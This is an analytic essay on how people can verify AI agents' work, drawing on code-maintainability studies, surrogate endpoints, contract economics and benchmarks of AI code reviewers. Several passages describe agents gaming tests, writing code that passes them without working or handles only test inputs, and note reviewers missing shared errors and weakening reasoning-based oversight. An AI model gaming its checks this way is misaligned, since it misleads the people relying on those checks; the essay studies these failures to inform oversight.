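In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite missing functions in real projects and kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. Agents then attempted a further task on both the AI-written and the human-written versions. They did worse on the AI-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

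*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass.

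Most of that gap came from failures the agents had left in their earlier code. When agents built on their own code, two thirds of the starting versions already failed tests from earlier changes, which were hidden from the agents. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (2.7 points better, within the margin of error).

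The experiments disagree about code that passes its tests. The projects in Pan and colleagues' study were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and a typical developer changed 17 lines. Patel and colleagues saw their largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and span more files. But OpenAI found many of that benchmark's tests faulty, and the tests that require details of the original code could favour work built on that code. The disadvantage is plausibly real in large projects and negligible in small ones, but neither experiment establishes this.

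Code quality declines over longer sequences of changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight rounds of new requirements. In 77% of runs, more of the complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, and the average cost per round rose by a factor of 2.2 from start to finish. Telling the agents to write clean code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. Some of the extra cost is expected as a program grows, and the study didn't have people do the same tasks for comparison.

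All three experiments used agents to make the later changes. The main experiment with people is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some wrote a feature with or without AI help, and others then extended it without AI. Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the extension took or how good it was. But this trial is older than the other three. It took place in late 2024, when people used AI as an assistant rather than delegating whole tasks to it.

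Records from real projects are hard to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 AI-written and 508 human-written files for at least six months. People changed the AI-written files less often, and bug fixes made up 12% of those changes, compared with 17% for human-written files. That might mean the AI-written code was good, that nobody used it, or that developers found it too hard to understand.

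Even whether agent code lasts longer than human code can depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code before someone changed it. People changed code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when each line counted as independent evidence. That number fell to three after accounting for how lines in the same project tend to change together.

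Problems in AI-written code often remain if nobody fixes them early. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used automated checks to track 464,900 problems that AI-written changes had introduced, most of them matters of style or clarity. About 21% of the problems less than three months old were still in the code, as were 23% of those over nine months old. The number remaining rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 in February 2026, largely because people were using AI to write much more code.

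### When the outcome doesn't settle the question

Even years of returns may not show whether an agent gives good investment advice, because luck can hide skill. Suppose an agent's portfolios beat the market by an average of two percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of ten points. After n years, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√n points. It takes 100 years for the true advantage to be twice that error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

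In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes comparing the results of 25 investment advisers at one firm over eight years. The average correlation between their rankings in different years was 0.01, so an adviser's results in one year barely predicted their results in the next. A client who judged an AI agent by last year's return would learn just as little.

Business strategy is even harder to check, because a firm that follows an agent's advice to enter a market sees how that went but not what would have happened if it had stayed out.

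### Early indicators and how they mislead

One remedy is to measure something now that predicts the later outcome. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours have grown after two years instead of waiting to see who is alive after five.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, sets them out as four conditions:

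- The treatment improves the final outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the final outcome are correlated.
- Once we account for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the final outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it fails if the treatment helps or harms in any way that bypasses the surrogate. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, because the drugs caused deaths in another way while suppressing the irregular heartbeats.

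Other surrogates are more reliable. In a trial for a cancer of the upper throat, *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* found that survival without progression at two or three years met the criteria as a surrogate for overall survival at five, which could give researchers an answer two or three years sooner. However, it met the last criterion because the researchers found no significant treatment effect left after accounting for the surrogate, and a trial can miss an effect that exists. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

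Validating a surrogate also requires waiting for the final outcome at least once, and the surrogate may not hold for the next drug if that drug works differently. The problem gets worse if an agent searches for drugs that score well on the surrogate, because optimizing for a measure makes it a less reliable guide to the outcome (Goodhart's law).

We can apply the last condition to code, with authorship as the treatment, passing earlier tests as the surrogate, and success on later changes as the final outcome. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, authorship made no clear difference once the inherited code had passed its earlier tests, so the tests were a good surrogate. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, authorship still mattered even when the code had passed. The usual measures of code complexity did little to explain why, and how the code checked its inputs and handled errors was a better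 predictor. A firm that accepted AI-written code because its complexity score was low would therefore be relying on a poor surrogate.

Early indicators can also make an agent's good recommendation look wrong. In the 1990s, the US Moving to Opportunity experiment gave some families in public housing vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. Early evaluations found little effect on earnings. Two decades later, Chetty, Hendren and Katz found that children who had moved before the age of 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties.

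### Backtests, staged release and warranties

A backtest applies a method to past cases whose outcomes are known, so it produces results in minutes. It works best when the future resembles the past and nobody has adjusted the method to fit the test. If someone tries 100 worthless trading rules and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, at least one will almost certainly look good.

The finance researchers McLean and Pontiff examined 97 published predictors of stock returns. The returns were 26% lower outside the period the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication, probably in part because investors had started using the predictors. Backtesting can also overstate an AI agent's skill. A model trained on text from 2026 may have been trained on reports of which companies did well in 2020, so its choices for that year can reflect memory instead of skill.

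Staged release limits how much damage can build up before the first outcomes are known. If the firm in the first example gives the agent 20 tasks a week instead of 200, it has 520 results in use after 26 weeks instead of 5,200. People have to do the other 4,680 tasks, and the firm has to wait for outcomes before giving the agent more. Many software releases move to the next stage after a few days without reported problems, which catches crashes but not flaws that take months to appear. Even 520 good outcomes would only rule out an error rate above about 0.6%.

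Warranties and deferred payment change who bears the loss from an error, but they don't make it appear sooner. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell insured outcomes, so that the customer pays for a result and the seller covers the damage if it turns out wrong. This suits errors that are easy to recognise and attribute once they appear. But the cover has to last as long as the delay. If flaws take four years to surface on average, 78% of them would appear after a one-year warranty had expired or a fee held back for one year had been paid. The seller may also have gone out of business by then, or may blame changes the customer made later. Insurers have trouble pricing the cover because nobody has seen enough outcomes yet, which is also why customers want it.

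### When can an expert's judgment replace the wait?

In the formula from Catalini and colleagues, more experience always lowers the cost of dealing with a long delay. Psychologists who study expert intuition would say that whether experience helps depends on where it came from.

Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. One of Hogarth's examples is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who became known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing between patients and so gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

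Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for relying on an expert's intuition. The situation has to be regular enough for early signs to predict the outcome, and the expert has to have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

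A long delay makes the second condition hard to meet. An investor who makes five investments a year, each taking seven years to play out, sees only 15 outcomes in the first ten years. A programmer can see that many compiler errors in a morning. The formula treats delay and experience as separate quantities, but when feedback is slow, people gain far less of the experience that would shorten the wait in the same ten years.

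The same expert can meet the conditions for one judgment and not for another. Kahneman and Klein point out that auditors may be good at judging figures such as unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A senior programmer can often tell at once that a change will be awkward to extend, having extended many like it. The same programmer has much less basis for saying that the change contains no security flaw, because they never learned about most of the flaws they missed in the past.

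Experience with people's work may also transfer poorly to an agent's. A lawyer may have learned over 20 years that careless drafting goes with careless research, but an agent can draft well and still misread a case. A firm can test whether its experts' judgment still works by having them record a prediction for each result on delivery and later comparing it with the outcome. With a 26-week delay and 200 tasks a week, the firm would start to get answers after half a year, but with a seven-year delay, the expert might retire before the first outcome is known.

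## What does the economics of contracts and outsourcing predict?

Long before AI agents existed, employers and clients paid for work they couldn't easily check. Economists have studied since the 1970s how they manage this, and the resulting theories predict which work people delegate and on what terms.

### Who should do the measuring?

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz consider two people who load heavy cargo onto trucks together. Their daily total is easy to weigh, but it doesn't show how much each person contributed, so either can slack off while the other bears part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz call measuring each person's contribution "metering". Their solution is a supervisor who watches the work, can hire and fire, and keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. The supervisor loses money when people slack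 off, and so has a reason to watch closely.

In *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, Barzel (1982) concludes that competition pushes sellers to measure the quality of their goods whenever it costs them no more than it would cost buyers. Suppose shoppers want oranges for their juice but can only judge them from the outside. A shopper who wants only the best quarter of a bin has to inspect about four oranges for each one they buy, and the next shopper will inspect many of the same oranges again. If the grocer sorts the oranges first, each one needs only one inspection.

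By the same reasoning, a company that sells an AI agent should test it on common invoice layouts once, so that thousands of customers don't have to run similar tests. But the customers then have to trust the seller. Barzel points out that if buyers test only the exposed end of a rope, the maker can save money by strengthening only that end.

Sometimes the buyer can measure a product's quality more cheaply than the seller, by using it. The owner of a new car finds its defects by driving it, so a warranty can cost less than a search for every defect at the factory. A warranty works only if the seller can tell whether the owner caused the damage. Barzel thinks this is why new cars come with warranties and used ones usually don't.

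Barzel also predicts where one firm's work will end and another's begin. Firms trade with each other at stages where the product is easy to measure. Between those stages, a single firm does the work and monitors inputs, such as its employees' hours. Canned salmon should change hands more often than fresh salmon on its way to the consumer, because its quality changes less. This suggests ending an AI agent's part of a job where a person can check the result. A lawyer might ask the agent for a list of cases with links to the relevant passages, and then write the argument without the agent.

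### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists also classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give everyday examples:

- Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before buying.
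- Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns how good it is by drinking it.
- A car repair is a credence good, because the owner may never learn whether the car needed it.

A car owner can't tell from driving the car whether its brake shoes needed replacing. As Emons (1997) explains in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, new ones work equally well whether or not the old ones had worn out.

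One piece of an agent's work can contain all three. Before accepting a program, a firm can test whether it adds up a sample order correctly. By using the program, the firm learns whether it can handle a busy day. The firm may never learn whether the program has a security flaw if no attacker finds one.

People regularly pay mechanics, doctors and lawyers for credence goods. If delegation were worthwhile only when checking was easy, they would mostly delegate work that resembles search goods instead. So either the benefits are large enough to justify the risk, or something else makes up for the lack of checking.

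### When rewarding what you can measure backfires

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might respond by working harder, or by neglecting what the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. One South Carolina teacher responded by giving students the answers to a state test.

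A small version of their model shows when a reward does more harm than good. Suppose a programmer divides the day between making code pass its tests, which the employer can measure, and making it easy to maintain, which the employer can't. With a fixed wage, the programmer willingly spends four hours on each. Each $50 increase in the bonus per hour of progress on the tests adds an hour of test work but takes half an hour away from maintenance, because the extra work leaves the programmer with less energy.

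An extra hour on the tests is worth $100 to the employer. The last three columns show the combined daily gain to the employer and programmer, minus the burden of the programmer's extra effort. The bonus cancels out because the employer pays it and the programmer receives it.

| Bonus per hour on tests | Hours on tests | Hours on maintenance | Gain if a maintenance hour is worth nothing | Gain if it is worth $100 | Gain if it is worth $200 |
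|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | 5 | 3.5 | $75 | $25 | −$25 |
| $100 | 6 | 3 | $100 | $0 | −$100 |

In the bottom right cell, two more hours on the tests are worth $200, but the lost hour of maintenance costs $200 and the extra effort costs the programmer the equivalent of $100. If B₁ is the value of an hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and k the unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained, the best bonus is

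B₁ − kB₂

Here k is 0.5, so the best bonus is $100, $50 or nothing, depending on what maintenance is worth. If an hour of maintenance were worth more than $200, the employer would do better to discourage work on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. If the worker has no preference between the tasks, any bonus for the measured one draws all their effort to it, so the best bonus is zero. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, so they can reward speed with less risk of shoddy work.

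The comparison has to rest on an AI agent's training and instructions, because the agent doesn't earn a bonus or get tired. Training that scores a model only on tests reinforces whatever behaviour passes them, whether or not the code is easy to maintain. Telling an agent that any work that passes will be accepted can have a similar effect within one task. The counterpart of k is how often the easiest way to pass conflicts with the rest of the job. Strong pressure to pass is safe when a computer checks the proof of a correctly stated theorem, because the agent can pass only by proving the theorem. If the tests cover few cases, the easiest way to pass may be to write code that handles only the test inputs.

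The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to ask the agent for the whole job and use the tests as evidence for the person checking the work, rather than as the agent's goal. This takes almost no effort, but it can't undo behavior the model learned in training.

METR's study of maintainers fits the economic model only in part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher test scores came with more code changes that passed the tests but didn't work, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. A new AI model can get better at everything at once, but the programmer in the example has limited energy to divide. METR didn't vary how the models were trained, so we can't tell from its results whether rewarding models for passing tests caused either change.

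Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide tasks by how easy they are to measure. They find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and offer strong rewards only to the first. This closely resembles the advice to give agents the checkable work and keep the rest for people. But the remedy requires tasks that can be separated, and passing tests and being easy to maintain are qualities of the same code, so they can't be assigned to different workers.

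### What do firms and cities keep in-house?

If measurement matters this much, firms should hire outsiders for work they can measure and use employees for work they can't. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein tested this in 1984 on makers of electronic components, many of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others.

According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales, for example because people sold in teams. The need for specialised training did not significantly predict the choice, although a rival theory holds that firms bring work in-house to avoid depending on a supplier with specialised skills or equipment. Anderson's companion study, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, covered 159 sales districts of 13 manufacturers and reached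 the same main finding. Firms tended to replace commission with supervision where performance was hard to evaluate.

The largest body of evidence comes from city services. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) analysed how 1,043 US cities provided services ranging from rubbish collection to policing. Cities used only their own employees in 60% of cases and private contractors in about 20%. Levin and Tadelis also asked 23 city managers to rate 30 services on how hard it was to measure quality, how unpredictable the work was, and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. They combined the answers into one score for contracting difficulty.

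Cities were at least eight percentage points less likely to use a private firm for a service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for, a fall of about 40% from the average. Police work was the hardest to contract for, and nearly 90% of cities that provided it used their own employees. Vehicle towing was among the easiest, and private firms did it in over 80% of cases. Cities were also less likely to use private firms for services where residents reacted quickly to poor quality.

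The managers' three ratings were so closely correlated that Levin and Tadelis could not separate their effects. Part of the 40% might therefore reflect the fear of depending on one contractor rather than measurement.

Cities can also share the work of providing a service with a contractor. Brown and Potoski (2003), in *Transaction Costs and Institutional Explanations for Government Service Production Decisions*, used a 1997 survey of city and county governments and found that they relied more on their own employees and on these joint arrangements when a service was harder to measure. A city might collect rubbish on urban routes while a private firm covers the suburbs. The city can then compare the firm's price and quality with its own, and can take over if the contract fails. A company could similarly keep doing a small share of a task by hand after giving the rest to an agent.

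In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why quality can suffer when a contract can't specify it, and apply their model to prisons. A contract can set the number of guards, but it is much harder to specify how well they avoid using force. Suppose a private prison can save $15,000 a year by replacing an experienced guard with a poorly trained one, and the extra violence does $25,000 of harm. The company makes the change because it keeps the saving and prisoners bear the harm. A public manager who can't keep the saving has less reason to make the change, but also less reason to look for better ways to run the prison.

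The company selling an AI agent might keep the savings from poor work, even though the agent itself doesn't. A vendor that charges a fixed price per finished task can save money by switching to a cheaper model or running fewer internal checks. If customers can't see the drop in quality, the vendor is in much the same position as the prison company.

Some findings don't fit the measurement theory. City managers said it was hard to write performance contracts for legal services, but cities often hire outside lawyers. Levin and Tadelis suggest this is because cities usually pay lawyers for their time, not for results. Cost also affects outsourcing. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Intel, Texas Instruments and other companies moved some or all of their major product lines to outside sales agencies in the 2001 downturn, although a downturn doesn't obviously make salespeople easier to evaluate.

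The make-or-buy evidence shows that people delegate hard-to-measure work on different terms, not that they avoid delegating it. A city that runs its own police force still delegates the work to police officers, but it pays them for their time, trains and supervises them, and doesn't try to write down every result it wants.

### What replaces checking for doctors and lawyers?

A patient usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that even after a problem seems fixed, people worry that they paid for work that was unnecessary or never done. Licences, liability and reputation each partly make up for the buyer's inability to check.

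A medical licence certifies the doctor, so the cost of assessing each doctor is spread over thousands of patients. Barzel argues that medical schools and qualifying exams make American doctors similar enough that patients can choose almost at random, which saves them the effort of comparing doctors. The profession also discouraged comparison by restricting advertising. Barzel sees the restrictions as a way to avoid wasteful searching, but they could also have protected doctors from competition.

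Qualified experts can still be tempted to sell unnecessary treatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. We would expect this gap if some surgeons recommend operations that an informed patient would refuse, though doctors may also differ from their patients in other ways.

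Dulleck and colleagues compared remedies in an experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment but didn't know which. The seller knew, and could provide too little, provide too much, or charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. The table shows the results when buyers couldn't choose or recognise their sellers. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

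| Rule | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Buyers given too little when they needed the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Seller must provide enough treatment | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| Seller must charge for the treatment provided | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Ruled out |

Dulleck and colleagues call the second row liability. In the third row, the buyer can confirm which treatment they received, but not whether they needed it. Standard theory predicted that this would work as well as liability because sellers would set prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment, but sellers almost never set such prices. An AI agent's log has the same weakness, since it can show what the agent did but not whether the problem required it.

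The experiment makes liability look stronger than it is in practice, because its rules prevented sellers from providing too little. A real client has to discover the error, prove who caused it and find someone able to pay. In a later article, *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, Barzel argues that contractual guarantees require objective measurements that a court can verify, whereas people in long-term relationships can rely on subjective judgment. A vendor could therefore guarantee much more easily that an agent copies invoice amounts correctly than that it gives good strategic advice.

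Reputation had less effect in the experiment. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised the share who traded from 45% to 63% when there were no other rules, but made no significant difference when there were. Letting buyers choose among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but did not reliably make sellers provide enough treatment. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation helped more with experience goods. That makes sense if reputation depends on buyers finding out how good the work was, although the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

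Even with no rules to stop them cheating, 27% of the sellers were honest and provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A good lawyer's clients may rely partly on this kind of honesty, which neither the contract nor the threat of a lawsuit supplies.

### Where an AI agent differs from a contractor

An AI agent has no pay to withhold and no reputation to damage, so threatening either doesn't work as it would with a human contractor. But the company that sells the agent can lose income and reputation, and so can the person or firm that uses it and is answerable for the results. Liability and reputation can therefore still improve the agent's work indirectly, by giving sellers and users a reason to train, test and check it better.

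Some contracts make strong rewards safe by giving the worker a stake in the long-term result. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, with managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees own their business, so they lose money if it deteriorates. An AI agent can't have such a stake, so anyone who pushes it hard towards a short-term measure needs another way to protect what the measure leaves out.

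Restrictions carry over to AI agents better than rewards do. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will limit outside activities most strictly when the main job is hard to measure, because they can't use rewards to keep the worker focused on it. A firm can similarly limit which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. This is often easier with software than with people, but it prevents only some kinds of harm and doesn't improve the permitted work.

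Agents are also cheap enough to run more than once. Few clients would pay two lawyers to write the same memo, but two attempts by GPT-5 at an average GDPval task cost less than $2. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong. It makes the same mistake every time on 50 of them, and the other 50 are random slips that differ between runs. Two runs will disagree on about 97 tasks, where at least one run slipped, and a person can check those. The runs will agree on the other 903, including the 50 that the agent always gets wrong, so comparing them won't catch those mistakes.

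Repeated mistakes are a larger problem when many people use the same agent. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each have a 2% chance of misreading a new law. If they read it independently, about 20 will get it wrong, and colleagues who read it correctly may notice. If they all rely on one agent with a 2% chance of misreading it, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 2% chance that everyone does. The average number of errors is 20 either way, but an insurer that can afford 20 claims might not survive 1,000. However, once someone finds the shared agent's mistake, the vendor can correct it for everyone at once.

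A brand name can reassure people who use an agent, provided the agent stays the same. Barzel explains that a company known for canned peas spends money to keep their quality constant, so that shoppers don't have to test them again each season. Even an improvement at the same price can be a problem, because it gives shoppers a reason to compare cans again. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a customer who trusts the brand still has reason to test each new version.

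The price gap between an agent and a human worker is also much larger than the gap in ordinary outsourcing. Levin and Tadelis found that cities that contracted out ten percentage points more of their services spent about 3% less per resident, although contracting may not have caused the saving. Running GPT-5 on a GDPval task cost less than 1% as much as hiring an expert. Because the potential saving is so much larger, a firm could reasonably give an agent work that a city would hesitate to give a contractor, even if checking it is expensive. The evidence from sales forces and cities is therefore more useful for predicting which tasks people will delegate first than how much they will eventually delegate.

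## Can AI systems do the checking?

A client who can't judge a contractor's work can hire an inspector, but the inspector may charge as much per hour as the contractor. An AI checker, by contrast, costs about as little to run as the agent whose work it checks. If AI checkers catch enough errors, verification cost will fall along with production cost, and people's time will no longer limit how much they can safely delegate.

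### The case for AI checkers

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, argues that agents have made checking much less work. Programmers used to limit the number of tests because they took so long to write, but now they can ask an agent for them. Osmani, who works at Anthropic, favours two kinds of test. An end-to-end test uses the finished program as a customer would, for example by signing up, adding an item to the basket and paying for it. A property test states a rule that must always hold, such as that a balance never goes below zero, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. The agent runs the tests, fixes what fails and tries again before anyone looks at the work. A person is still responsible for what the firm releases, but now reviews evidence as well as code.

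Agents can also review one another's work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that this can take less compute than writing the code, because writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer at OpenAI caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code.

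Some programmers have already stopped reading code. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a setup in which agents write and check the code and another model checks their evidence. Bronsdon handles only exceptions and decisions that need judgment, though he would still have people read code that could endanger lives. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

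### What do AI code reviewers catch?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stronger tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. Each model saw the original request and the patched code, and could write and run its own tests. An effort setting controlled how much work it did before giving a verdict.

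| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected | Average price per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

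About one in six Django patches that pass the original tests fails the stronger ones. Reviewing 1,000 such patches with Opus at medium effort would cost about $95. Opus would reject 88 of the 167 wrong patches and 48 of the 833 correct ones. If people then read only the 136 rejected patches, at 20 minutes each, they would spend 45 hours instead of 333. But 79 wrong patches would be accepted without anyone reading them, and the share of accepted patches that are correct would rise only from 83% to 91%.

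For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged that the request did not require the behaviour the stronger test checks, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. No person has confirmed those judgments.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced known bugs to the changes that had introduced them, then asked AI reviewers to review those changes. The best reviewers, which used OpenAI models from 2025, found about a third of 174 known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, so a team could like its comments without realising how many defects it missed. Finding a third is still better than it sounds, because the projects had accepted all of these changes, so their own checks had not stopped the defects either.

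*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%, so judging it by its verdicts alone would overrate it.

Commercial reviews can cost over 100 times as much as those in Shen and colleagues' test. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that assigns a team of agents to each code change. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. On Anthropic's own code, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures suggest the findings are worth reading, but they don't measure how many defects the agents miss.

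Every finding also takes up some of a person's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want their reviewer to report findings for which this sum is as high as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, looking into a finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. Checking a finding that is 75% likely to be right then saves about 34 minutes on average, while checking one that is 15% likely to be right loses about five. OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some bugs to get fewer false alarms. A review with no comments is therefore weaker evidence that the code is sound than the same result from a reviewer that reports every suspicion.

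### When checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. But if the second misses 80% of the errors that the first missed, both miss 16%, and adding the second has achieved little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures the value of a second check by the share it catches of what the first missed:

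1 − (chance that both miss) / (chance that the first misses)

The second checker catches 1 − 4/20, or 80%, of the errors the first one misses if the two are independent, and 1 − 16/20, or 20%, if they aren't. It catches 80% of all errors in both cases, so a firm can't tell from its overall score how much adding it would help.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Claude found 56 of them in a new session. Adding a second Claude review brought the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead brought it to 85. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed. Together the two models missed 65, more than the 54 expected if they had missed errors independently. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4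 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports a similar benefit from using a second company's model. In 51 cases, another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. The records come from one programmer, and some of the bugs were in code added after Claude's review.

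Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that judges another model's work will tend to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself.

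Having models vote on an answer doesn't reliably catch errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

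A checker that runs the code has an advantage over one that answers exam questions, because the result of a test doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But the test can contain the agent's mistake. In the earlier discount example, an agent that misread "$100 or more" as "above $100" could write a test that expects no discount at exactly $100. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written tests repeated the error patterns of the model that wrote them. Faulty code is less likely to pass an end-to-end test than a test of one function, but the end-to-end test would contain the same misunderstanding if the same agent chose the expected price.

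A checker can also look for signs of shortcuts in the agent's visible reasoning, but UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee this way.

### An equation for AI checkers

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can create false confidence. When AI can also check the work, the cost in their model becomes the lower of the earlier formula for a human check (wage × feedback delay / experience) and a new amount for an AI check:

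verification cost = min(w × t / S, ξ / K)

In the term ξ / K, K is the available computing power and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the cost of AI checking for a given K. As K grows, this cost falls and more tasks appear affordable to check. But the term doesn't include how many errors the check catches. It also omits the feedback delay, even though computing power can't show today how a ten-year investment will turn out.

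Catalini and colleagues account for the missed errors separately. Their model includes a rate at which agents' work drifts from what people want, and they multiply it by a factor far above 1 when the checker fails in the same ways as the agent that did the work. The measured share of work that somebody can check may then stay the same or rise while the work gets worse.

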